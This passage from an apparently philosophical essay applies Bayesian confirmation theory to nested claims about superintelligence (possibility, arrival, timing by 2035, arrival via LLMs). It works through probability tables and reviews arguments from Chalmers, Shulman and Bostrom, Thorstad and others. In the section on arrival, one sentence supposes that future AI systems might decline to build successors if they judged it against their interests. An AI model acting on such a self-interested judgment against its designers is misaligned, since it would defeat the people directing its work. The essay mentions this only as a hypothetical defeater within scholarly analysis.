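The objection about measurement is stronger. One common measure of support is the new probability divided by the old one. By that measure, the neuroscience discovery supports all four of Ana's claims equally, because it multiplies the probability of each by about 1.05. Someone using ratios could truthfully say that the discovery supports "superintelligence by 2035 from LLMs" as strongly as it supports mere possibility. In absolute terms, though, the probability of the first claim rises by 0.013 and that of the second by 0.047.

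Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, found a reverse puzzle about evidence against a claim. Suppose a different discovery is twice as probable if superintelligence is impossible. Ana's possibility claim falls from 0.90 to 0.82, her timing claim from 0.35 to 0.32 and her technology claim from 0.25 to 0.23. If we measure the loss by subtraction, the boldest claim seems to lose least, as if adding a date and a method had protected it. In their illustrative dialogue, a character named Dr. Cheap exploits this effect by attaching one irrelevant hypothesis after another to a claim that the evidence counts against.

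Crupi and Tentori propose measuring a rise in probability as a share of the distance to 1, and a fall as a share of the distance to 0. On this measure all three of Ana's claims lose the same share, one eleventh. The alternative is to accept that irrelevant additions to a claim weaken evidence against it as well as evidence for it. Crupi and Tentori reply that a refuted claim should always count as maximally disconfirmed, and their measure seems clearly better on this point. A proof that superintelligence is impossible would lower the probability of Ana's possibility claim by 0.90 and that of her technology claim by only 0.25, even though it would refute both.

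### When support does reach a weaker claim

The ace and chess tournament examples show that evidence can support a claim without supporting its consequences, but both are unusual. Philosophers have found several conditions that guarantee that evidence for a claim also supports its consequences. In each condition below, H1 is the stronger claim, H2 is a weaker claim that H1 entails, and E is evidence that supports H1.

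Kotzen's dragging condition, Pr(H2) < Pr(H1 | E), holds when the stronger claim (H1) is more probable given the evidence (E) than the weaker claim (H2) was before. The weaker claim can't be less probable than the stronger one, so the evidence must have raised the probability of H2 too, as if H1 had dragged it up.

Roche and Shogenji favour a screening-off condition. Where a stronger claim H1 entails a weaker claim H2, it reduces to Pr(H2 | E and not H1) ≥ Pr(H2 | not H1). This means that, assuming H1 is false, the evidence E does not count against H2. If the condition holds, evidence that supports H1 also supports H2.

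They also discuss an addition condition, Pr(H2 and not H1 | E) ≥ Pr(H2 and not H1). It holds when the evidence E does not lower the probability that the weaker claim, H2, is true and the stronger claim, H1, is false. Any increase in the probability of H1 then comes with at least as large an increase in the probability of H2.

Any one of these conditions is enough, so evidence for one claim can support another even when some of the conditions fail. Kotzen imagines a detective who is 0.2 confident that the butler committed a crime and 0.9 confident that someone on the mansion's staff did. New evidence raises the first figure to 0.3, which is still well below 0.9, so the dragging condition fails. But if the evidence concerns only the butler, the chance that another member of staff did it, given that he is innocent, stays at 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. The screening-off condition therefore holds, and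 the probability that someone on the staff did it rises from 0.90 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.875, or about 0.91.

Roche and Shogenji prefer the screening-off condition because it is easier to check. The dragging condition requires numerical estimates for two different claims, while screening-off requires only a judgement about which way the evidence points. Screening-off also covers every case that the addition condition covers, and more. Their preference makes sense for arguments about superintelligence, where people seldom have trustworthy numbers but can often say whether a piece of evidence would count against the alternatives.

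All three conditions fail in a well-known example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Seeing a striped, horse-like animal at the zoo supports the claim that it is a zebra, which entails that it is not a mule painted to look like one. But a painted mule would look the same, so the stripes also make a painted mule more probable and count against the weaker claim that the animal isn't one. The same thing can happen with AI tests. A high score supports the claim that a model worked out its answers, which entails that it did not recite them from its training data. But if reciting would have produced the same score, the score is no evidence against reciting.

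Yablo and Fitelson found a formula that covers every case in which H1 entails H2:

d(H2, E) = d(H1, E) − d(H2 ⊃ H1, E)

As before, d is the new probability minus the old one. The symbol ⊃ is the "if" of elementary logic, so H2 ⊃ H1 means "either H2 is false or H1 is true". It is false only when H2, the weaker claim, is true and H1, the stronger one, is false. If H1 is the technology claim and H2 is the timing claim, this happens only if superintelligence arrives by the end of 2035 by other methods. We call the probability of that situation the gap between the two claims.

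The proof takes three steps. The weaker claim is true if the stronger one is true or if we are in the gap, so Pr(H2) = Pr(H1) + gap. Since H2 ⊃ H1 is true everywhere outside the gap, Pr(H2 ⊃ H1) = 1 − gap. Putting these together gives

Pr(H2) = Pr(H1) + 1 − Pr(H2 ⊃ H1)

The same equation holds for the probabilities given E. Subtracting the old equation from the new one cancels the 1 and leaves the theorem.

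The weaker claim's probability changes by the stronger claim's gain minus the gap's loss. When the card is black, the probability of the ace of spades rises by 1/52. The gap consists of the other three aces, whose combined probability falls by 1/52, from 3/52 to 1/26, so the probability of an ace stays the same. In the chess tournament, the out-of-towners' probability rises by 0.1. The gap consists of the two senior locals, both men, whose combined probability falls from 0.2 to zero, so the weaker claim's probability falls by 0.1.

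So support passes exactly when the stronger claim gains more than the gap loses. Kotzen had doubted that any interesting condition was both necessary and sufficient for this, but Yablo and Fitelson think they have found one. Their result depends on measuring support by subtraction. If support is measured by ratios of probabilities, for example, comparing the support for H1 with the support for H2 ⊃ H1 is no longer a reliable test. The theorem is useful for identifying the gap as the thing to estimate, but anyone who applies it must first use judgement to estimate what happens to the gap.

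### An LLM success

Suppose an LLM completes a year-long research project with no human help. Ana returns to her five cases to work out how this affects the probabilities of her four claims. She gives each case a likelihood, which is the probability that the LLM would succeed if that case were true. She then applies Bayes's theorem, multiplying each case's old probability by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of these products.

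Ana gives the success a probability of 0.8 if LLMs will reach superintelligence by the end of 2035. She gives it 0.4 if superintelligence is possible but LLMs won't reach it by then, since LLMs might do research well without becoming superintelligent. If superintelligence is impossible, she gives the success 0.3, because whatever makes superintelligence impossible might also limit LLMs.

| Case | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
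|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon, by current methods | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.408 |
| Soon, by other methods | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| Later, by any method | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.180 | 0.367 |
| Possible but never built | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| Impossible | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.061 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.490 | 1.000 |

If we add up the cases as before, the success raises the probability of the technology claim from 0.25 to 0.41, the timing claim from 0.35 to 0.49, the arrival claim from 0.80 to 0.86 and the possibility claim from 0.90 to 0.94. The technology and timing claims are still more likely false than true.

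The theorem gives the same figure for timing. The probability of the technology claim rises by 0.158. The timing claim also covers "soon, by other methods", whose probability falls by 0.018, from 0.100 to 0.082. The probability of the timing claim should therefore rise by 0.158 − 0.018 = 0.140, and it does, from 0.350 to 0.490.

The dragging condition also holds between these two claims, because 0.41 is more than 0.35. Timing would still have risen if Ana had set the likelihood of the success, given an early breakthrough by other methods, to zero, because the technology claim alone would have ended at 0.44, above the old figure for timing. The dragging condition fails for arrival and possibility, which started far above 0.41. They rise anyway because the screening-off condition holds: even if LLMs don't produce superintelligence by 2035, the success is no evidence against it arriving some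 other way.

The gains shrink from 0.16 for the technology claim to 0.14, 0.06 and finally 0.04 for the possibility claim. Roche and Shogenji prove in *Dwindling Confirmation* that support never grows along a chain of claims if the evidence affects each later claim only through the one before it. Ana's example would have met this stricter requirement if she had also used 0.4 in the impossible case. The four claims would then have reached 0.40, 0.48, 0.84 and 0.92. An LLM success can thus slightly raise the probability that superintelligence is possible, even if it bears directly only on what LLMs will achieve by 2035.

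The table's likelihood of 0.4 for "Later, by any method" covers two cases: LLMs that succeed after 2035, with a probability of 0.15, and other methods, with 0.30. Ana might well think the research success more likely if LLMs succeed after 2035. Likelihoods of 0.6 for LLMs and 0.3 for other methods would have a weighted average of 0.4, so the probabilities of the four nested claims would stay the same. But the probability that current methods produce the first superintelligence at any date would rise from 0.40 to 0.59, and someone who follows only the four claims would miss this change.

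### Closing the rival programmes

Mira agrees with Ana about timing, arrival and possibility but is less confident in LLMs. She gives 0.10 to "soon, by current methods" and 0.25 to "soon, by other methods". Then she learns that every research programme working on an alternative to LLMs has closed. She puts the probability of these closures at 0.2 if one of the alternatives were about to succeed, 0.6 if LLMs were going to lead to superintelligence first and attract all the money, and 0.5 in the other cases.

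| Case | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon, by current methods | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
| Soon, by other methods | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.115 |
| Later, by any method | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.517 |
| Possible but never built | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.115 |
| Impossible | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.115 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.435 | 1.000 |

The probability of the technology claim rises from 0.10 to 0.14, but that of the timing claim falls from 0.35 to 0.25. As in the chess tournament, the evidence supports a claim and counts against something the claim entails. The timing claim falls by 0.097 because the technology claim rises by only 0.038 while the gap between the two shrinks by 0.135.

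Mira now thinks superintelligence by 2035 is less likely overall, because about half of the probability that the rival methods lost has gone to "later, by any method", which she now considers slightly more likely than not. A headline such as "LLMs now more likely to reach superintelligence by 2035" would be accurate about her beliefs, but a reader who concluded from it that superintelligence by 2035 had become more likely would misunderstand them.

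Mira's probability that superintelligence will arrive falls from 0.80 to 0.77. That is still high, so someone who used "confirm" to mean that a claim is highly probable given the evidence could say the closures confirm that superintelligence will arrive, even though they made it slightly less probable.

With the same likelihoods, the same news would lower Ana's probability for the timing claim only from 0.35 to 0.34, because she never expected much from the other methods it counts against. Two people can give a claim the same probability and read the evidence the same way, yet update differently because they expected the claim to come true in different ways.

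### Ruling out the technology claim

Now suppose that Ana, with her original probabilities, learns that LLMs will not produce superintelligence by the end of 2035. She deletes the case "soon, by current methods" and divides what remains by 0.75 so that it adds up to 1 again. The timing claim falls from 0.35 to 0.13, arrival from 0.80 to 0.73 and possibility from 0.90 to 0.87. Mira, learning the same thing, loses much less:

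| Claim | Ana before | Ana after | Mira before | Mira after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Timing | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Arrival | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Possibility | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

If the refuted claim had probability s and the weaker claim had probability w, the weaker claim's new probability is (w − s)/(1 − s). For Ana's timing claim this is 0.10/0.75. The numerator is the probability she had given to the weaker claim being true and the refuted claim false. Her timing claim depended mostly on LLMs, while her possibility claim hardly depended on them.

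The calculation assumes that Ana learns only that the technology claim is false. She would probably also learn why, and the reason could change how likely the other cases are. If LLMs failed because computer chips became scarce, the same shortage might hold back other methods, and the probability of the timing claim would then fall below 0.13. If they failed because they could not form new long-term memories, researchers and investors might move to designs that can, and early success by other methods would be more likely than the calculation implies.

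### Working rules

Refuting a weaker claim refutes every stronger one. But evidence that only makes a weaker claim less probable can make a stronger one more probable, as Mira's timing and technology claims show. The conjunction rule limits that increase. Since Mira gives her timing claim a probability of 0.25, she cannot give the technology claim a higher one.

Refuting a stronger claim lowers the probability of any weaker claim that was still uncertain, by an amount that depends on the routes that remain. Someone who argues that superintelligence won't arrive by 2035 because LLMs failed therefore has to say how likely the other methods were. Ana and Mira started with the same probability for the timing claim, but after the refutation one was at 0.13 and the other at 0.28.

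Evidence that superintelligence is possible does little, by itself, to show when it will arrive. After the neuroscience discovery, Ana's probabilities for an arrival by the end of 2035 and for a later arrival both rose slightly, but their ratio stayed at 7 to 9. Complete certainty that superintelligence is possible would raise her probability for an arrival by the end of 2035 only from 0.35 to 0.39 and leave that ratio unchanged. But a detailed design for a superintelligence that could run on computers already on sale would both show that the machine is possible and be a reason to expect it sooner. Ana would then need to give the early cases higher likelihoods than the later ones, and defend the difference.

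## How to judge whether superintelligence is possible and whether it will ever arrive

Of the four claims, the claim that superintelligence is possible has the best evidence, because the human brain is already a physical system with general intelligence. But defenders of this claim sometimes predict a date from evidence that doesn't support one, and some critics argue against one way of building superintelligence as if that ruled out every way. For superintelligence to arrive, it must not only be possible, but people must also keep trying to build it, have enough resources and avoid destroying themselves first.

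### The brain as an existing example

A human brain can learn a language, prove a theorem and plan a war. If it does all this through physical processes alone, the laws of nature allow a physical system with human-level general intelligence. The same laws apply whether a system grew or was built, so they allow an artificial one too. We don't need to know how the brain thinks to accept this. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote the roboticist Hans Moravec's comparison with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people mastered it.

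The argument fails if something nonphysical drives our behaviour and no artificial system could reproduce it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some views on which consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger view. He adds that we know too little about the brain to settle the matter. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raised a different doubt, that a system could duplicate our behaviour and still lack understanding or a mind. That doubt doesn't affect the possibility claim, because superintelligence is defined by how well a machine performs intellectual tasks.

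We can't infer from the brain's existence what an artificial equivalent would cost, when or how anyone could build one, or whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human.

### Emulating the brain

In his emulation argument, Chalmers goes a step further and predicts human-level AI. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and that humans will be able to emulate it before long. Emulating a brain here means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Such an emulation would be AI, so he concludes that there will be AI unless something intervenes.

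Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as we like, and therefore can follow any machine that consists of them. This supports emulation in principle, but "before long" needs separate evidence about progress in biology and computing, and he is much less sure about the timing. When the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate, Chalmers answered with rough estimates, which he said "are not science". He expected good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure inside neurons and the brain's overall layout, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

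The emulation argument strongly supports the possibility of human-level AI and weakly supports a date some centuries away, but it doesn't show which method will succeed first.

### Repeating what evolution did

Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Humans have foresight, so in Chalmers's view they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success is a sign that the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. This version needs independent evidence that engineers are good enough at finding solutions. In the second, engineers run an artificial version of evolution on fast computers, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

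Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of animal neural activity in one year. They put the number of neurons alive at any one time at about 10²⁵, ten times their figure for insects alone, to allow for other animals. With simple model neurons that each take 1,000 operations per second, the simulation would need 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second. Allowing for simpler and more detailed models, they give a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10¹⁶. At the rate of improvement they cite, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, another century would bring computers only to about the bottom of the range.

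Engineers could avoid repeating much of natural selection. Much of it acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as defences against parasites, and engineers needn't reinvent the chemistry of cells. Shulman and Bostrom say these shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25. That range is too wide to settle whether the method is practical, though they doubt that it is. The estimate therefore counts against one route to superintelligence, but needing a lot of computation doesn't make superintelligence impossible.

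### Why our own evolution may mislead us

Shulman and Bostrom also identify a flaw in the inference from "it evolved here" to "it isn't very hard". Every civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution produced its ancestors, whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or takes so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is because there is nobody to notice on the planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

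This selection effect weakens the argument that engineers will find the problem manageable, but it doesn't weaken the argument from the human brain. Human brains exist, so the laws of nature allow them, even if intelligence evolved only on Earth.

How much the effect weakens the evolution argument depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from our own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly selected from some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence also favours hypotheses on which there are many observers. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

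With self-sampling alone, heads and tails start out equally likely. Everyone is in such a room after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so learning that you are in one raises the probability of heads to 100/101. If you add self-indication, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number then cancels that advantage, making heads and tails equally likely.

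Under self-sampling, the fact that we evolved tells us nothing about how hard intelligence is to evolve, since all evolved intelligent beings live where intelligence evolved. Self-indication multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy rather than hard to evolve by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, even if all the biological evidence pointed the other way by a trillion trillion to one. They must also be certain that we live in a universe with infinitely many observers like us if they give that any chance at all. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to self-indication, but it is suspect because it would let us settle a biological question with almost no biological evidence.

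Without that rule, we need evidence that our existence didn't guarantee, such as the intelligence of octopuses. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately from ours. Humans could have existed without any of these animals, so the animals' intelligence is evidence that a complex brain can evolve from a primitive nervous system without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom caution that all these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and evolving that first nervous system might have taken extraordinary luck. They also note that no other living species has reached human level, although humans may have prevented this by driving their closest relatives extinct.

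Timing provides more evidence. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. We hear only from those who succeed. In their attempts, all the hard locks take about equally long, whether a lock would normally take an hour or a million years. The time left over tends to be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next, so a large remainder suggests few hard locks.

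The Earth probably had about 1.1 billion habitable years left when humans appeared. If our evolution had required seven hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet's habitable life, only 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. Our evolution is therefore very unlikely to have required hundreds of such steps. Under the same model, more than one hard step is unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But intelligence took most of the available time to appear, which is evidence that it is not very easy to evolve.

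Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolution argument still has perhaps moderate support. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers treats it as secondary and relies mainly on brain emulation. That seems right, since an emulator could copy an existing brain no matter how much luck its evolution took.

### Is human level a ceiling?

A superintelligence would be much more intelligent than the best humans, so we need a reason to think that intelligence can go that far beyond ours. There is no known example of such intelligence, so the reasons are weaker than the reasons to think that machines can match us. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the highest intelligence that physics allows. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, who doubted that machines would go far beyond us, agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed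 for a civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers replied that it would be just as surprising if the two were close together.

Biology gives a more concrete reason. Shulman and Bostrom note that greater intelligence often requires an animal to use more energy or have a longer childhood, and that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits. The human brain is therefore a compromise between intelligence and an animal's need to find food and survive to breed. A machine with its own power station wouldn't have to make the same compromise.

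Chalmers thinks humans are unlikely to be at a local peak, where every small change makes things worse even though better designs exist, because a mind can vary in so many ways. He adds that designers can jump to a distant design that evolution could not have reached by small steps. A harder problem is that abilities may not rise together. A machine that keeps getting better at programming might not get better at science or at making peace, and Chalmers says how strongly such abilities are linked is an open question. Superintelligence requires performing far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so a ceiling on many of them would rule it out.

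Chalmers concedes that he has no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible, by which he means machines that exceed us as far as we exceed mice. A much lower limit on intelligence would still allow machines that significantly outperform all humans. Ana, who gives a probability of 0.10 to superintelligence being impossible, should probably assign most of that to a limit on intelligence and little to the mind being nonphysical. She could still reasonably be almost certain that human-level artificial intelligence is possible.

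### Gödel's theorem

Gödel's incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system cannot prove every true arithmetical statement if it is capable of basic arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can list its axioms. Lucas's argument against AI is that, for any given machine, a human can see the truth of a statement the machine cannot prove, so human minds surpass every machine. The physicist Roger Penrose similarly concluded that no computational machine can emulate human thought.

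Chalmers thinks Lucas's and Penrose's arguments both fail, but he also replies that even if they succeed, the case for superintelligence doesn't require the machine to be an ordinary computer. Penrose believes that the brain is a physical mechanism that exploits quantum processes no algorithm can capture. If he is right, engineers could try to build a machine that exploits the same processes. His argument therefore applies only to programs on ordinary computers, including LLMs. Lucas's conclusion sounds broader, but it applies only to machines that work like formal systems.

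The logician Selmer Bringsjord used a related argument against Chalmers. He claimed that human thought is more powerful than any ordinary computation, while AI can never go beyond ordinary computation. Chalmers's reply raises a difficulty for Bringsjord whether or not he is right about human thought. If human thought is ordinary computation after all, then so is the thinking of everything from mice to Einstein, and we have no reason to think that Einstein was near the limit of what such computation can do. If human thought is more powerful than that, natural processes made it so, and an artificial system might use those processes too.

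Superintelligence might be possible even if there is some ability that computers can never have. For example, a machine unable to recognise certain truths about its own rules could still far exceed the best humans at medicine, engineering, law and most of mathematics.

### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human intelligence comes from the brain and body, a complex system that keeps changing in response to its surroundings. They claim that nobody can model such a system mathematically with enough accuracy to make it work in a computer. They conclude that no computer will ever have human-level general intelligence, because computers can only run mathematical models.

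A good reply is that an emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, which is all Chalmers requires. A weather simulation can't predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day next year, but it can produce realistic storms and seasons. Similarly, an emulated engineer would need to design bridges as well as a human engineer does, but wouldn't need to choose the same designs. To refute this, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that intelligence depends on the details that a simulation gets wrong.

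Developers also don't need a model of an ability to build a machine that has it, because they can write a learning procedure that lets the machine acquire the ability from examples. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that past examples are a poor guide to a system that keeps changing. That is a fair worry about machines that learn only from stored data, but it applies less to machines that keep learning from their surroundings, and not at all to an artificial system that isn't a computer. So their argument would rule out one very large class of machines, but it doesn't show that the laws of nature forbid superintelligence.

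### A proof about learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, give a more precise argument. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so that some algorithm behaves as humans do. They deny that anyone can find such an algorithm in a realistic time by learning from human behaviour, and they conclude that any AI systems people build in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" of a human mind.

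Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and of what humans do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would:

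Pr(A(s) ∈ B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of things humans might do in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be very small, and it can shrink as the complexity of the situations, n, grows, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Dr Ingenia needs only a small but non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

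The proof shows that an efficient solution to her problem would also solve another problem that computer scientists consider intractable. In that problem, you receive examples with yes-or-no labels and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for a huge range of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

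If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, you could give it the labelled examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts never beat guessing, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. Her method would therefore provide an efficient way to solve an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that she cannot have such a method, on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution.

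Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out the gap described earlier between human behaviour and data of any kind. The gap is in the step that applies Dr Ingenia's method to the labelled examples. If her method works only on human behaviour, the contradiction disappears. If it must work on any pattern, the theorem is correct but shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

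Guerzhoy shows how flawed the proof is by applying it to photographs instead of human behaviour. The proof uses no facts about humans, so it would also show that no program can efficiently learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, or even to tell dark pictures from light ones. Programs had learned to classify ImageNet pictures by 2012.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof in its present form, but the proof might be repairable. People can carry out some procedures, such as encryption, whose results are very hard to predict from examples, and a defender of the proof could argue that human behaviour contains many of these. Guerzhoy answers that people can do little of this in their heads. When they use pen and paper, a record of the intermediate steps could make the procedure much easier to learn. A repaired proof would also have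 to deal with the assumptions that designers build into a learning system, which can make it good at one kind of data even if it is bad at others.

Even if the proof were repaired, it wouldn't refute the claim that superintelligence is possible, and van Rooij and colleagues accept that human-like AI is possible in principle. Dr Ingenia may use any method, but she has to start from records of human behaviour, whereas someone who emulates a brain starts from measurements of the brain. A superintelligence could also outperform humans without behaving like them. The proof would matter most to the claim that superintelligence will come from current methods, because LLMs learn largely from text that humans wrote.

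### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, and he says his reasons don't imply that such rapid growth is physically impossible.

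He first argues that sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. He then gives four reasons to expect a slowdown, one of which is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on research.

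Bottlenecks can also limit progress. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical limits make chips harder to improve. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely produces dangerous heat. Performance also grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other fields, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements.

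Thorstad also criticises the evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. Chalmers had noted that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that Turing was an exceptional designer, which isn't the same as being exceptionally intelligent. Both criticisms seem right, and one early success is poor evidence about later rounds of self-improvement.

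But by Thorstad's own arithmetic, something that grows at 2 per cent a year becomes a thousand times as large in about 350 years. Growth at that rate would make superintelligence by 2035 very unlikely, but it wouldn't prevent it from arriving in the 24th century. His reasons would count against superintelligence ever arriving only if the slowdown were so severe that progress stopped before reaching it, and he doesn't argue that it would be.

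Chalmers's 2012 article, a response to McDermott, offers the best reply to Thorstad's doubts about very high intelligence. Even if machines never get much better at thinking than the best humans, they could still think faster, and there could be many more of them. Chalmers imagines a system that does in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He judges that it would be as far above us as we are above dogs, perhaps even mice. This requires a speed-up of more than a hundred million times, which he doesn't show anyone could achieve.

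A much smaller increase might be enough for less demanding definitions of superintelligence. A thousand copies of an excellent researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a human, would do 100,000 years of thinking every year. They would still have to wait for experiments, factories and power stations, the kinds of bottleneck Thorstad describes. So the reply supports the possibility and arrival claims much more than the timing claim.

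### From "possible" to "will arrive"

Superintelligence will arrive only if people or their machines can build it with resources they can obtain, keep wanting to build it, and survive until they succeed. Any of the obstacles Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a war or a ban on the research, could prevent this. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last through many generations of machines more intelligent than humans. But the machines might decline to build their successors, either because humans designed them that way or because they saw that it wasn't in their interests.

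Chalmers doubts that a ban could last indefinitely. When he discussed the question at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that their government wouldn't try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Such competition keeps the effort going, although it might also increase the risk of a war that ends it.

People often skip these conditions by appealing to time. If superintelligence is possible and the future is very long, they say, someone is bound to build it eventually. Whether this follows depends on how the chance changes from year to year. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the chance of arrival in each year, given that superintelligence hasn't arrived before then. It never arrives only if every year fails, so

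P(ever arrives) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

If the chance of arrival is 1 per cent every year, the probability of arrival within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the centuries pass. But if the chance starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by 2 per cent of itself each year, so that it is 0.98 per cent in the second year, the probability of arrival over all future time is only about 39 per cent.

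| Chance of arrival each year | Within 100 years | Within 500 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | 99% | approaches 100% |
| 1% at first, shrinking by 2% of itself each year | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 5% | 7% | approaches 100% |
| 1%, with a 0.5% chance each year that progress ends for good | 52% | 67% | 67% |

Whether superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually depends on whether the yearly chances add up to a finite number. In the second row they add up to 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. When each chance is small, the probability that superintelligence never arrives is close to e raised to minus that sum, which here is about 0.61. In the third row the sum grows without limit, so superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually, but it would take about 10³⁰ years for its arrival to become more likely than not. An undated claim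 that superintelligence will arrive can therefore be almost certainly true without mattering to anyone alive today.

The yearly chance of superintelligence arriving could shrink if the easier ideas run out, as Thorstad expects, if resources become scarce, or if a ban becomes harder to reverse. It could also grow as knowledge accumulates and computers improve. Anyone who says that arrival is only a matter of time assumes that the chance won't shrink too quickly, and should be able to explain why.

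The last row adds the risk of a permanent end to progress, through extinction or a ban that nobody ever lifts. Superintelligence arrives only if it comes before that end. If the yearly chances of both are constant and a permanent end is half as likely as arrival, the probability that superintelligence ever arrives is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. This probability depends on the ratio between the two chances. Ana thinks that superintelligence, if possible, has a probability of 0.89 of arriving. Her figure would be right if arrival were eight times as likely as a permanent end in any given year.

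These calculations also assume that we know the yearly chances. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.8 to superintelligence having a constant 1 per cent chance of arriving each year, and 0.2 to it having no chance, perhaps because it will always cost too much. The probability that it ever arrives is then only 0.8, even if the future is endless. If a century passes without superintelligence, the probability that there was never a chance rises from 0.2 to 0.41, and the probability of eventual arrival falls to 0.59.

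## How to judge whether it will arrive soon

Someone can be nearly certain that superintelligence will arrive and still think it very unlikely to arrive before 2036. To judge the timing claim, we need evidence about dates. People usually get it from base rates, trends or forecasters, and each source requires its own assumptions.

### Three ways to reach a date

A base rate is how often events of some kind have happened in the past. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the record contains only failures, but an old formula called Laplace's rule of succession can still turn them into a forecast. Suppose n years have passed without success, and at the start we considered every yearly chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of success within the next m years is then

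m / (n + m + 1)

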